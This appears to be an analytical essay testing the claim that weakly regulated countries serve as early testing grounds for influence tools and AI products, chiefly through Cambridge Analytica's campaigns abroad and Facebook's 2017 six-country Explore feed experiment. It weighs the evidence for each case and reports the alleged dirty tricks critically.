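# Weakly Regulated Markets as Early Testing Grounds for AI Products and Influence Tools

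## What the testing-ground claim says

The testing-ground claim is that companies and political consultants first try manipulative or risky technologies in countries with weak oversight, learn what works, and then take them to richer countries with stricter rules. Writers have made this claim about election consultancies, digital identity schemes and AI products in general. If it is true, people in poorly protected places bear risks so that others can have a more refined product, and what happens to them is also an early warning for everyone else.

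The strongest scholarly version of the claim comes from *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), written by two researchers at the AI company DeepMind and one at the University of Oxford. The paper discusses beta-testing, which means trying early versions of software on real users to find faults and tune the system. According to the paper, some organisations use foreign countries as testing grounds for predictive systems "specifically because they lack pre-existing safeguards" on the handling of data, or because the tests would be illegal at home. The claim covers only organisations that test abroad for these reasons.

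The sentence is part of a larger argument about the survival of colonial patterns of power after colonial rule has ended, which the paper calls coloniality. The paper argues that AI has its own centres, including the large technology companies, and its own peripheries, whose people have little say over systems that affect them. It traces this pattern through five areas: algorithmic decisions by public agencies, badly paid data labelling, beta-testing, national AI policy and international development projects. It cites the colonies of the British empire, where doctors and scientists tried out new forms of practice, as a precedent for beta-testing.

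That history is a good reason to look for the same pattern in software, but it cannot show why a particular company chose a particular country, and the paper offers little evidence on that point. The only source it cites for the sentence is a 2013 United Nations report on cloud computing in developing countries. Two of the paper's examples are elections in Nigeria and Kenya that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked on. The Kenyan one was in 2017, after the American election that made the firm notorious. The other two are a child-welfare algorithm that the New Zealand government aimed first at Māori, and predictive software that the American firm Palantir ran with the New Orleans police without public approval. These two concern the treatment of people with little power in their own country, which is a serious problem but a different one from companies going abroad to test products.

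Some sources use "testing ground" more loosely, and their claims can't be checked until the different meanings are separated. Talking Points Memo's *Cambridge Analytica’s Trial Runs in the Developing World*, an opinion piece, combines several reasons for starting in poorer countries: little law, little technical defence, little attention from the world's news media, and little capacity to hold a foreign company to account. Verdict, a trade publication, has written that poorly regulated states become testing grounds for tools of repression. Its example is Kenya's digital identity card, though the Kenyan government introduced that card for its own population. Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa’s algorithms?* (2026) describes the continent as a testing ground for a geopolitical contest over resources, ideologies and supply chains, which need not involve testing products on people.

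### Weak oversight

Oversight is weak where nobody is likely to detect, stop or punish a harmful deployment, because law, enforcement, courts or the press are weak. A country can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another.

Egypt's data protection law entered into force in October 2020, but the government didn't issue the detailed rules needed to apply it until November 2025. Those rules closed what *Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law*, a report in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, calls "a long-standing enforcement gap". Companies then got a one-year grace period, and the law firm Kennedys, in a piece also titled *Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law*, expected full enforcement by October 2026. For about six years, then, a count of countries with data protection laws would have included Egypt, even though companies that broke its law faced little risk of penalties.

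Kenya has roughly the opposite mixture. AllAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) lists it among the countries that have only proposed a draft AI law. (More than a dozen African states have adopted national AI policies since Mauritius did so in 2018, but these policies set out aspirations and do not bind companies.) Yet Verdict itself reports that the Kenyan government's identity card met public and judicial scrutiny when it launched in November 2023. A company that looked only at AI statutes would underestimate the scrutiny it could face in Kenya.

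The World Justice Project, which ranks countries on the rule of law, scores regulatory enforcement, civil justice and open government as separate factors. Different aspects of the rule of law can also move in opposite directions. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the only rule-of-law indicator to improve across Africa over the past decade, while the impartiality of the judicial system deteriorated most. Whether oversight of a technology company weakened in those years therefore depends on whether the police or a judge would have had to act against it.

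Courts and redress matter most to the people whom these products and tools affect. In an argument summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun emphasises that companies deploying AI in Southern countries meet "fewer resources and institutions to help protect marginalized people's rights". The press matters because it exposes what companies do. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) argues that public anger can restrain a company even where its conduct is arguably legal, but only if the public can see that conduct. Companies do not face this restraint where there are no reporters to cover them.

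Permissive rules differ from weak oversight. In 2016 Britain's financial regulator opened a "regulatory sandbox", where start-ups could run limited tests of their products under lighter rules. Amazon moved drone development to Canada and Britain when American rules were restrictive and test permits slow. Pollman describes both cases, and both show companies taking their experiments where the rules suit them. But these countries had working regulators and courts, and a company that hurt someone there could expect consequences. Oversight can also be weak inside a rich country, and *Decolonial AI* presents New Orleans as an example.

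### Terms that overlap with the claim

An influence tool is a technique or product meant to change what people believe or do, such as voter profiling, covert messaging, engagement design (features built to hold a user's attention) or persuasive chatbots. The definition depends on purpose, so a tool that persuades nobody still counts. This matters for political consultants, whose methods may be partly sales talk, as Talking Points Memo also suspected. A consultant whose tool doesn't work may still want a foreign campaign to advertise to future clients.

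Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity where the rules are lightest while keeping its benefits elsewhere. The idea is common in finance and tax. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman repeats a textbook example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in which a company that would otherwise incorporate in Delaware incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its underlying business.

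Companies can practise regulatory arbitrage without running an experiment or entering a poor country. Before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect, Facebook changed its terms to move responsibility for 1.5 billion users' data from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was less strict. Companies also warn legislators about regulatory arbitrage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that it will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. This forecast, from an interested party, is about where companies will build their systems and leaves open which populations they will try them on.

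Ethics dumping means exporting research or testing that people at home would forbid or condemn to places with less protection; medical trials moved abroad are the familiar case. The phrase goes back to the European Commission's *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, a call for research proposals from 2014. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Dumping*, give three criteria that their collected cases all met:

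- a partner from a high-income country took part in a collaborative project in a low- or middle-income one;
- the project included an activity that the partner's home country would consider unethical, prohibit or severely restrict;
- the research harmed or exploited participants, local researchers, communities, institutions, animals or the environment.

The criteria for ethics dumping do not include motive. When Schroeder and colleagues sorted 28 cases by the conduct of the rich-country researchers, they found double standards, but also patronising attitudes and lack of due diligence. The University of Lancashire's *Preventing Ethics Dumping with a Global Code of Conduct* refers to "deliberate or accidental" export. Mohamed and colleagues use the term more narrowly than the people who study the practice, applying it to organisations that choose a country because it lacks safeguards. A careless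 team can commit ethics dumping without considering the local law, and it can meet the criteria without bringing home anything it learned. The criteria also apply to software, since the European Commission counts disregard for privacy as ethics dumping and applies the idea to every scientific discipline.

A soft launch is a limited release in one or a few markets before a general release. It overlaps with beta-testing, but "beta" describes the state of the software, while "soft launch" describes the order in which markets receive it. Companies routinely soft-launch products, and can do so as easily in a rich country as in a poor one.

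A testing ground, in the strict sense, is a place where someone uses a tool partly to learn how it performs, intending to use it elsewhere. An ordinary customer wants the tool for its own ends, as the Kenyan government wanted an identity card. A cheap market attracts sellers because users, staff or advertising cost little there, and the sellers may have no plans beyond making sales. A dumping ground receives products that the maker already understands, perhaps because stricter countries will no longer take them. People in a dumping ground can be harmed more than people in a testing ground. One country can be several of these at once. For example, a government may pay for a system while the vendor keeps the data and improves the product for its next client.

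### The four conditions

The full claim is true of a case only if four things are true together.

- **First use:** the tool appears in the weakly overseen place before it appears in stricter ones.
- **Learning:** the deployer gathers results there.
- **Selection:** weak oversight is a reason for the choice of place. It need not be the only one.
- **Transfer:** the deployer carries the tool, or a lesson from it, elsewhere.

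Suppose a firm in a strictly regulated country builds a chatbot that messages undecided voters and argues with them. In March it runs the chatbot in a country whose data regulator has no investigators. The firm gives half the voters a version that plays on fear of crime and the other half a milder one, then compares how many in each group change their minds. A manager wrote in the planning memo that no authority there would ask questions. In the autumn the firm sells the more effective version to a party at home. This firm meets all four conditions, so the testing-ground claim is true of it.

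If the firm had already run the chatbot at home the year before, the foreign country would have been at most a second testing ground, and events there would have come too late to warn anyone at home. If the firm had instead supplied the chatbot to a foreign party for a fee and measured nothing, the party would have been a customer, and the autumn sale would not have drawn on anything learned from the voters abroad.

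Suppose instead that the memo had recommended the country because the founder spoke the language and messages cost a tenth as much to send. The voters would have had the same experience, but weak oversight would no longer explain why it happened to them, and there would be less reason to expect a stricter law to send the firm elsewhere. Finally, if the firm had gone bankrupt in the summer with its results unread, nobody would have benefited from its experiment on those voters. Any wrong it did them would remain, but the results would have posed no threat to the next country.

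So the conditions that matter depend on the person. A voter abroad may have a grievance even if neither selection nor transfer holds, while a legislator in the firm's home country who is thinking only of the home electorate would care mostly about transfer.

### What could establish each condition

The claim that a tool was first used in a weakly regulated market is the easiest to check because it depends on dates, which can be found in release notes, contracts, app-store records and election calendars. One earlier use in a strictly regulated country refutes it. But the dates are of little use until both sides agree on what counts as the same tool, because a consultancy can describe a method as new in every country it visits, and a critic can trace almost any method back to some earlier campaign.

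Evidence of learning can be found in experiment plans, internal reports that compare versions, and contract terms that let a vendor keep the data. Nearly all commercial software records how people use it, so usage records alone don't show that a market is a testing ground. Evidence that someone varied the tool on purpose, or wrote up the results for use in another country, is much stronger.

Good evidence of transfer is the same code, the same staff, or a sales pitch to the second client that cites results from the first. Resemblance between two campaigns is weaker evidence, because both may have copied common practice. Talking Points Memo argues partly from resemblance, observing that one campaign looked much like another a year later. Lessons are harder to trace than code, because employees can remember them and use them in a new job.

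Selection is the hardest to show, because it requires evidence that the company would have been less likely to enter the country if oversight had been stronger and everything else the same. Other conditions usually differ too. A country with a weak regulator may also have low wages, cheap advertising and few established competitors, and any of these could explain the choice. Pollman's point about limits applies here, because a company that chooses a place for its laws also has to accept its talent, investors and markets. This is why technology companies keep expanding in San Francisco, New York and Seattle at great expense when they could find lighter rules elsewhere. Weak institutions can even deter a company, since a court too weak to punish it may also be too weak to enforce its contracts. The World Justice Project notes that multinationals routinely consult governance data when they assess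 country risk and decide whether to enter a market.

The most direct proof would be a planning document that compares countries by legal exposure. Companies have strong reasons not to write one, or to leave that part of the discussion to their lawyers. Former employees can testify, but many will have known what the company did without taking part in the decision about where to do it. Executives' boasts to clients are even less reliable evidence.

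Short of an admission, the best evidence of a company's motives is probably how it behaves when the law changes. Facebook's change of terms is persuasive because the company moved the users it could move as a strict law approached. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) applies the same logic to sales of crypto tokens. In July 2017 the American securities regulator signalled that such sales could fall under its rules, while Europe as a whole made no comparable change. A jump in European sales just afterwards would suggest that American enforcement was the cause, although the paper acknowledges that other explanations need considering.

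Egypt's staggered dates would allow a more precise test. If companies went there because it had no data protection law, their interest should have started to fall around October 2020. If they went because nobody enforced the law, the change should come around 2025 or 2026. These dates may not match exactly, because companies that see a new law coming may leave early, and others may stay because they have customers by then.

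The known cases can also mislead in either direction. A weak press is part of weak oversight, so cases where oversight is weakest are the least likely to come to light. Reporters looking for scandal have little reason to write about an uneventful trial in Canada. A fair test of whether a company picks trial sites for their weak oversight would need its full list of sites, including the well-governed ones, and the countries it considered and turned down.

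## Cambridge Analytica and the elections it worked on before 2016

Cambridge Analytica is the usual example of the claim that influence tools are tested early in weakly regulated markets. Outsiders know more about it than about most political consultancies because British investigators seized its computers and former employees gave their papers to Parliament.

Cambridge Analytica grew out of SCL Group (Strategic Communication Laboratories), a British contractor that worked mostly for defence clients and also ran election campaigns. In 2011 Alexander Nix, later Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, formed an offshoot called SCL Elections. Cambridge Analytica came later and was mainly a brand for the American market. SCL Elections transferred its intellectual property to the new company, the billionaire Robert Mercer took most of the shares, and SCL's staff did the work. Witnesses and journalists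 often use one name for both companies, which has caused mistakes about dates.

Most public knowledge of the foreign campaigns comes from a British parliamentary inquiry. *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2018), the interim report of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, draws on company papers, former employees and hidden-camera footage from Channel 4 News. In the footage, Nix and his colleague Mark Turnbull boast to a reporter posing as a client. Nix later blamed "exaggeration and hyperbole", but the committee did not believe him. He had reason to exaggerate when selling and to play things down when testifying, so neither version is reliable without other evidence.

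The chief witness was Christopher Wylie, SCL's research director from mid-2013 until late 2014, who described the firm in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). He knew its American data work first-hand. But he joined after the elections of 2010 and early 2013 and left before Nigeria's in 2015, so his evidence on those elections came from documents and other people's accounts. Brittany Kaiser, another former employee, also testified.

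### St Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago

SCL worked on the 2010 general election in St Kitts and Nevis. The committee received evidence that SCL arranged a sting on the opposition leader, Lindsay Grant. A temporary SCL employee posed as a property investor and offered Grant a bribe while SCL filmed. Nix paid the employee about £10,000. When MPs asked Nix about the sting, he did not deny it and compared it to Channel 4's undercover reporting.

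The money behind the campaign may explain why SCL was there. *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), the parliamentary committee's final report, concluded that Henley & Partners, which manages the sale of passports for governments, had paid for SCL's services. Henley denies directly funding any Caribbean campaign. By 2014 passport sales brought in revenue worth about a quarter of the country's economic output, so a friendly government was valuable whether or not anyone learned anything from the election.

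According to papers that Wylie gave to Parliament, SCL designed a campaign of political graffiti in Trinidad and Tobago, also in 2010. The graffiti was meant to look like the work of young people, so that the client party could adopt matching policies and take credit for listening to them. The journalists Delić and Bassant, however, reported that SCL designed the campaign, called "Do So!", to discourage black Trinidadians from voting, and that Jack Warner, a former vice-president of FIFA, personally paid for it. Another version of their investigation, Oštro's *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad*, adds billboards and music videos to the methods and says the campaign "may have swayed" the election towards Warner's party, the United National Congress.

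A later project in Trinidad looks more like a trial of technology. Wylie told the committee that AggregateIQ, a Canadian software company that SCL's staff lists called "SCL Canada", looked for a way to get the whole country's raw browsing records from internet providers. He said the client was the minister of national security, and that he had given the committee contracts and emails. In his later book, Wylie dates the data work to 2013 and claims that the government allowed it, according to *UNC Govt violated citizens’ privacy* (Singh, 2019).

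The politicians deny this. Kamla Persad-Bissessar, the prime minister at the time, called statements linking her government to the firm "a malicious, deliberate falsehood" (Greaves, *Persad Bissessar denies involvement with British political consulting firm*). Her party complained that Wylie had produced no contract or cheques to prove that anyone had hired him (Stabroek News, *Trinidad UNC says Cambridge Analytica story is a fairy tale*, 2019). The next government wanted Wylie to testify before a parliamentary committee, Global Voices reported. He was more cautious before the Canadian parliament's Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He spoke of an attempt to procure browsing histories (*Evidence*, 2018), which leaves open whether the firm ever got any.

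### Nigeria

A wealthy Nigerian hired the firm to help President Goodluck Jonathan win re-election in 2015, according to media researchers Brian Ekdale and Melissa Tully in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Wylie testified that the firm hired Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence company, to hack the medical records and private emails of Jonathan's opponent, Muhammadu Buhari. Kaiser said she did not know the contractors but remembered two people who came to the office for about an hour and plugged something into a computer to show information from the opposing campaign.

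Nix told the undercover reporter that the firm had used Black Cube, but later told MPs that he had been "totally mistaken". The committee noted that another source, whom it did not name, had verified Wylie's account. Two former employees agree that somebody brought in information taken from Buhari's side, but claims about who took it remain allegations.

Both also gave Parliament a video that showed people being dismembered and burned alive, with messages portraying Muslims as violent. (Buhari is a Muslim.) Wylie said that AggregateIQ distributed the video. Jeff Silvester of AggregateIQ told the committee that his company had refused SCL's request to advertise it. On either account, SCL wanted Nigerian voters to see it.

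An SCL promotional document describes a different tactic in Nigeria. SCL advised its client that persuading opposition supporters to stay home might work better than courting swing voters. Local religious figures then held anti-election rallies in opposition strongholds on polling day. The committee gives no date for this campaign, so it may not have taken place in 2015.

### Kenya

The firm apparently worked for Uhuru Kenyatta in both 2013 and 2017, but there is little evidence of what it did. Turnbull told the undercover reporter that it had rebranded Kenyatta's party twice, written the manifesto and carried out two rounds of 50,000 surveys. The company's website also carried a case study on Kenya from 2013 or earlier. The evidence for 2017 is somewhat better. *Further questions on Cambridge Analytica's involvement in the 2017 Kenyan Elections*, by the campaign group Privacy International,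 says the group's sources confirmed that the firm was gathering survey data for the ruling party and managing the president's image. African Arguments, a site for commentary on African politics, mentions a reported fee of six million dollars.

People have also blamed Cambridge Analytica for things that others did or that nobody has traced. In 2017, two inflammatory online campaigns attacked the opposition candidate, Raila Odinga. Privacy International traced them to Harris Media, a Texas agency that used Google's advertising system to place them above ordinary search results. Cambridge Analytica denied any involvement with Harris Media. Opposition bloggers published a page of what they said was an internal memo about the firm's tactics, but a spokesperson called it "entirely fabricated", as reported in Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017).

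### The Philippines

The evidence is weakest for the Philippines. In an interview with the Philippine news site Rappler, Wylie said SCL had a relatively long history in the country's politics and he believed it had an office there. He knew of work for a candidate whose description fits Rodrigo Duterte, who won the presidency in May 2016, but he could not confirm it and had not worked in the country himself. Rappler's chief executive, Maria Ressa, mentioned a photograph of Nix with Duterte's staff in late 2015. The photograph is equally consistent with a contract and an unsuccessful sales visit.

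Ressa and Wylie also pointed out that the Philippines had more compromised Facebook accounts than any country except the United States. This does not show that the firm experimented on Filipinos, because the figure counts people whose data an app collected. The Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan built the app, which gathered data on its users' friends all over the world. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), found that the data Kogan passed to SCL concerned American voters.

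### The dispute over effectiveness

Academics disagree about how much the firm achieved in Africa. Gabrielle Lynch, Justin Willis and Nic Cheeseman, who study African elections, argued in The Conversation that its impact had been "massively exaggerated", largely because of its own claims. In Nigeria, Jonathan lost despite the advantages of office. Before Kenya's 2017 election, the three researchers set up several Facebook profiles with different backgrounds and tracked the political material each received. All the profiles received the same negative line about Odinga, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was sending different messages to different voters.

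They added that most Kenyans were not on Facebook and got their news mainly from the radio. Scaremongering also predated Cambridge Analytica. In 2007, Odinga's rivals handed out flyers that showed his head on the body of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator. The three academics also thought exaggeration suited almost everyone, since it helped the firm find clients, gave journalists a bigger story and gave losing parties someone to blame.

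The profile test is good evidence that finely targeted Facebook advertising did not decide the Kenyan election, but it could not detect every kind of targeting. Invented profiles can pick up advertisements aimed at a type of person. However, Facebook also lets advertisers upload a list of particular people and advertise only to them, as Wylie explained to the Canadian committee, and an invented person would not be on such a list. The test also could not detect messages on WhatsApp, where, according to Privacy International, some Kenyans received appeals that quoted their own constituency and polling station. It was unclear who had sent them.

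Vito Laterza replied in *Cambridge Analytica, African Elections and Western Double Standards* that targeted advertising was only a small part of what the firm offered. It also sold fake profiles, entrapment and old-fashioned public relations, and Turnbull had not mentioned targeted advertising when he talked about Kenya. Laterza thought Facebook material could reach people who were not on Facebook through people who were, and that a few swing voters could decide an election. He wanted official inquiries in the affected countries, and asked why meddling in African elections should cause less concern than Russian meddling in Western ones.

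Laterza is right about the range of methods, since neither the sting in St Kitts nor the alleged hacking in Nigeria involved advertising. That range is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the methods changed any votes.

*African Elections as a Testing Ground* (Ekdale and Tully, 2019) studied four Nigerian and Kenyan newspapers and found 31 articles on Cambridge Analytica in the Nigerian papers and 74 in the Kenyan ones up to December 2018. None of the articles added any detail about what the firm had done, because the papers were repeating the international coverage. The many articles about Cambridge Analytica in Africa therefore go back to a small number of British and American reports.

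In their summary for The Conversation, Ekdale and Tully write that Cambridge Analytica used African elections as a testing ground for tactics it later exported to more lucrative markets. Their study could not establish this, because it examined newspapers and not the firm's records.

A firm can learn from a campaign that loses, so failure to win votes would not refute the testing-ground claim. The timing of each campaign and the methods the firm was using by then matter more.

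### Checking the dates

Some published versions of the claim cannot be right. African Arguments states that Cambridge Analytica tested its tactics in Kenya before it came to the United States. According to the article, the company was incorporated on 31 December 2013, two months before Kenya's 2013 election. But Kenyans voted in March 2013, almost ten months before the company existed, and the article itself says Kenyatta took office in April 2013.

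The statement could be true if "Cambridge Analytica" were changed to "SCL", but it would then mean much less. Wylie told the committee that SCL had no data assets before he joined in mid-2013. Anything SCL tried in Kenya that spring was therefore not the data-driven profiling that later made Cambridge Analytica famous.

Kenya's 2017 election took place nine months after the 2016 American election, so it could not have been a rehearsal for it. Nigeria's 2015 election and the Philippines' May 2016 election came before Donald Trump's victory, but the firm had already had a chance to try online targeting on Americans. According to the ICO, AggregateIQ was placing online advertisements for SCL's American clients in October 2014, just before that year's congressional elections.

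That leaves the cruder methods of 2010, the surveys and branding in Kenya in 2013, and the browsing-data scheme in Trinidad. It is unclear whether the firm used even these first in those countries. Nix told Parliament that the firm had been running election campaigns since 1994, sixteen years before the Caribbean campaigns of 2010, so it could have used similar tricks earlier in a country with stricter rules.

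### What the firm learned, and what it carried to America

The best-documented experiment was on Americans. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had been studying how to profile people's psychology from their online data, including the pages they "liked" on Facebook. Kogan's app combined users' answers to a personality quiz with their likes, and also collected their friends' likes. According to Wylie, the first step was a small pilot to see whether Facebook users could be matched to an electoral register. A larger pilot in May 2014 covered 10,000 people who joined the app. It went well, and in June SCL signed a much bigger contract with Kogan's company.

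The ICO examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and the Information Commissioner reported the findings to Parliament in a letter of October 2020. Kogan's company supplied SCL with data on about 2.1 million American voters in autumn 2014, and eventually on about 30 million. SCL matched these people by name, date of birth and location to the voter files and consumer data it already held. It then used machine learning to predict traits such as party loyalty and to find clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertisements.

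SCL downloaded free, widely used software libraries and tried different models and settings to see which gave the most accurate predictions. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought that their accuracy for anyone else "was likely much lower". Internal messages showed that staff had doubts too, and worried about the gap between the firm's public statements and what it was really doing. The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

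Cambridge Analytica's profiling system was built on research at a British university, data on Americans and standard software, and did not come out of the elections in poorer countries.

It is also unclear how much the system mattered in 2016. The Trump campaign paid Cambridge Analytica $5.9 million in that election cycle, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *MUR 7147 Supplement* (2020), a filing with the federal election regulator. But PolitiFact notes that the campaign reportedly used the Republican Party's voter files, not the firm's data, to identify likely supporters. The ICO could not determine whether any campaign had used particular data from Kogan, but it found evidence suggesting that the firm had applied similar personality models to the Republican Party's data.

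The ICO concluded that SCL and Cambridge Analytica took no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries about data held by UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the European Union. In an annex to its letter, the ICO also mentioned a limited analysis of UKIP membership data for the campaign group Leave.EU. Kogan's data on American voters would have been no use in a British referendum. The ICO found signs of a 2014 plan to profile British voters in the same way, but SCL seems to have dropped it.

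AggregateIQ is the best candidate for transfer. Wylie told the Canadian committee that its first project for SCL was in Trinidad. In early 2014 SCL commissioned it to build Ripon, a tool that helped American campaigns organise canvassing by door, telephone and email. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019) confirms that the company then worked for high-profile campaigns in the United States and Britain, including Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. AggregateIQ's staff brought any skills they had picked up in Trinidad to this later work. But the ICO found that the company's work for Vote Leave used the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tools, and its description of Ripon includes nothing that came from Trinidad.

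There is less evidence that the firm set out to learn from its foreign campaigns. The Kenyan surveys, if Turnbull described them accurately, were routine polling work. The Nigerian promotional document comes closer to showing this intent, because in it SCL drew a general lesson, that keeping opposing voters at home can work better than winning over undecided ones, and used it to attract new business.

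The researcher Emma Briant argues in *Report on Cambridge Analytica*, a submission to the United States Senate, that the firm's power came from its willingness to abuse data and people, and that focusing too much on its technology only promotes it. If she is right, its staff may have learned abroad mainly how much they could get away with. This is plausible but very hard to trace. The committee only warned that bad practices abroad "risk making their way into UK politics".

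### Whether weak oversight was the reason

The main evidence on how Cambridge Analytica chose countries is Wylie's interview with Rappler. He said it was harder to experiment in the United States, Britain or Europe, where regulators, police and the press were robust. He called countries with widespread corruption and no balanced media an "ideal petri dish type situation". He said that if a technique failed there, nobody would catch the firm, and if it worked, the firm could use it in other countries.

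This is a direct statement from a former insider about both where the firm tested techniques and its later use of them elsewhere. But it is very general. Wylie named Southeast Asia, Africa and the Caribbean but gave no example of a technique the firm tried in one country and then used in another.

His evidence to the committee suggests a different motive. He said that campaigns in small countries paid little, and that the firm made its real money afterwards by introducing companies to the ministers it had helped to elect and taking a cut of the deals. He also said that Nix had offered Ghana's health minister political services and proposed to bill them as a health research programme. In this account, weak oversight still mattered because it made such deals easy, but the firm would have been exploiting these countries for profit and would not have needed to test anything.

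Parliament's list of places where the firm worked fits poorly with the petri-dish account. It includes Germany, Australia, the Czech Republic, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, and a firm looking for weak oversight would have had little reason to go to most of these. The list may be far from complete, since Ekdale and Tully mention leaked documents about work in 68 countries.

However, the list has its own weaknesses. It includes Australia and the Czech Republic because Nix and Turnbull mentioned them to the undercover reporter, so those entries rest on boasts, as do the claims about Kenya. The list also doesn't show what the firm did in each country. It could have run opinion polls in Germany and stings in the Caribbean. The best-documented dirty tricks took place in St Kitts, Trinidad and Nigeria, which fits Wylie's account. But the committee examined those campaigns closely and not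 the German or Australian ones, so the pattern may partly reflect where it looked.

The firm may also have had reasons other than weak regulation for choosing these countries. Consultants go where someone will pay them, and in St Kitts and Nigeria the people who probably paid had their own reasons for wanting a particular winner. Wylie said that Nix's talk of Eton and his Mayfair offices impressed clients in Commonwealth countries, and that SCL's directors had useful contacts in Africa. He also said that heavy use of the internet and social media made the Philippines attractive.

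Kenya's oversight was mixed. It had no data protection law until 2019, but Privacy International points out that British law applied to a British company's use of data wherever the company worked. Kenya's Supreme Court was strong enough to annul the 2017 presidential election. Kenyan newspapers wrote about Cambridge Analytica before that vote, while the Nigerian papers in Ekdale and Tully's study published nothing about it until March 2018.

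The committee also saw an internal summary of a May 2015 SCL management meeting about a campaign in Argentina. The summary mentions fake social media accounts and retired intelligence officers, but the committee does not report any mention of Argentine regulators.

The clearest sign that the firm wanted to escape regulation comes from Britain. The ICO found that SCL, in its last phase, was drawing up plans to move its data offshore to avoid the ICO's scrutiny, but the company went out of business before it could carry them out. The move would have been regulatory arbitrage. The plans show that managers considered legal risk when deciding where to keep data, at least once they were under investigation, but they do not explain why SCL had gone to Trinidad or Nigeria years earlier.

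The United States, though a rich country, was permissive about data privacy, the area of law that mattered most for profiling. SCL's richest files were on Americans, and in September 2015 they included about 500 items of consumer data on each of 160 million people. The country had no general federal privacy law, and a firm could buy much of this information from commercial brokers. American election law was stricter, and its limits on foreign involvement were one reason for setting up Cambridge Analytica as an American company. Wylie told the Canadian committee that the most concerning misuse of data had been in the United States.

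### Verdict by country

On the public evidence, none of these countries meets all four conditions. Trinidad comes closest, because the 2013 project involved new technology and the contractor went on to work in America. But the case depends heavily on Wylie's account, and the politicians involved deny it.

| Campaign | First use | Learning | Selection | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Kitts and Nevis, 2010 | Possible for the sting | No evidence | Unproven; passport sales are a rival explanation | Nix later boasted of similar stings to a supposed client; no known use in a stricter country |
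| Trinidad and Tobago, 2010 | Possible for the fake youth campaign | No evidence | Unproven | No evidence |
| Trinidad and Tobago, 2013 | Possible for the browsing-data scheme | Plausible if the scheme went ahead, which is disputed | Unproven | Partial: the same contractor, but no known code or results |
| Kenya, 2013 | Possible for surveys and branding; not for data profiling | Surveys for the client, by the firm's own account | Unproven | Partial: the firm advertised the work to later clients |
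| Nigeria, 2015 | Fails for online targeting; unknown for hacking | Partial: a promotional document draws a lesson from an undated campaign | Unproven | No evidence |
| Philippines, 2016 | Fails for online targeting; otherwise unknown | Asserted by Wylie, who did not work there | Asserted by Wylie | Asserted by Wylie, without an example |
| Kenya, 2017 | Fails: it came after the American vote | No evidence | Unproven | Impossible for the 2016 votes in Britain and America |

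## Platform experiments and why a country is chosen

Large platforms offer better evidence than Cambridge Analytica on how companies choose countries for testing, because they test new features constantly and millions of users can see the changes. Facebook ran the best-known of these tests in six countries from October 2017 to March 2018.

### Facebook's six-country feed test

Facebook's News Feed, which users see when they open the site, mixed posts from friends with posts from "pages", which newspapers, shops, charities and political parties use to reach their followers. On 19 October 2017, Facebook removed page posts from the main feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka, leaving only friends' posts and advertisements. Users there had to click a new button called Explore to find posts from a newspaper they followed, and pages had to pay to return to the main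 feed, according to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017). Users elsewhere also got an Explore button, but WP Tavern, a news site about web publishing, describes theirs as a way to discover people and pages they did not yet follow.

Publishers noticed within days. Filip Struhárik, an editor at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, published data on sixty of the country's largest media pages. The BBC's *Facebook's News Feed experiment panics publishers* reports that Slovak publishers were getting a quarter of their previous interactions. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) reports that traffic in Guatemala fell by 66% at the news site Soy 502 and by 57% at Nómada, a small digital magazine. In Cambodia, Khmerload, a site for viral stories, lost half its reach.

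Some of these figures are rough. Nómada normally got just under half its traffic from Facebook, so a 57% fall is more than the test alone could have caused, unless the figure counts only visits from Facebook. Political turmoil in Guatemala had also pushed up readership in the weeks before. Enrique Naveda, director of the investigative site Plaza Pública, allowed for this by comparing the new figures with a typical week, and visits from Facebook were still down 48%. Facebook's change is by far the most likely reason so many Slovak pages lost reach at the same time.

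Dina Fernandez of Soy 502 thought Facebook was looking for new revenue. Nómada's editor, Martín Rodríguez Pellecer, feared that public debate would become "only a budget competition". In Cambodia, the ruling party already faced accusations of silencing the opposition and independent media before the 2018 election, and those groups relied on Facebook to answer its propaganda. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) reported similar damage to independent voices in Serbia. Many readers may not have noticed the change, since Khmerload surveyed a small number of its users and most did not know that its posts had left their main feed.

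Fernandez said that Facebook had told Soy 502, one of its partners, that a drop was coming. But Khmerload's chief executive, In Vichet, learned about the test from press coverage two days after it began. The press freedom group RSF (Reporters Without Borders) complained that Facebook had given the media in these countries no warning, which Fernandez's account partly contradicts.

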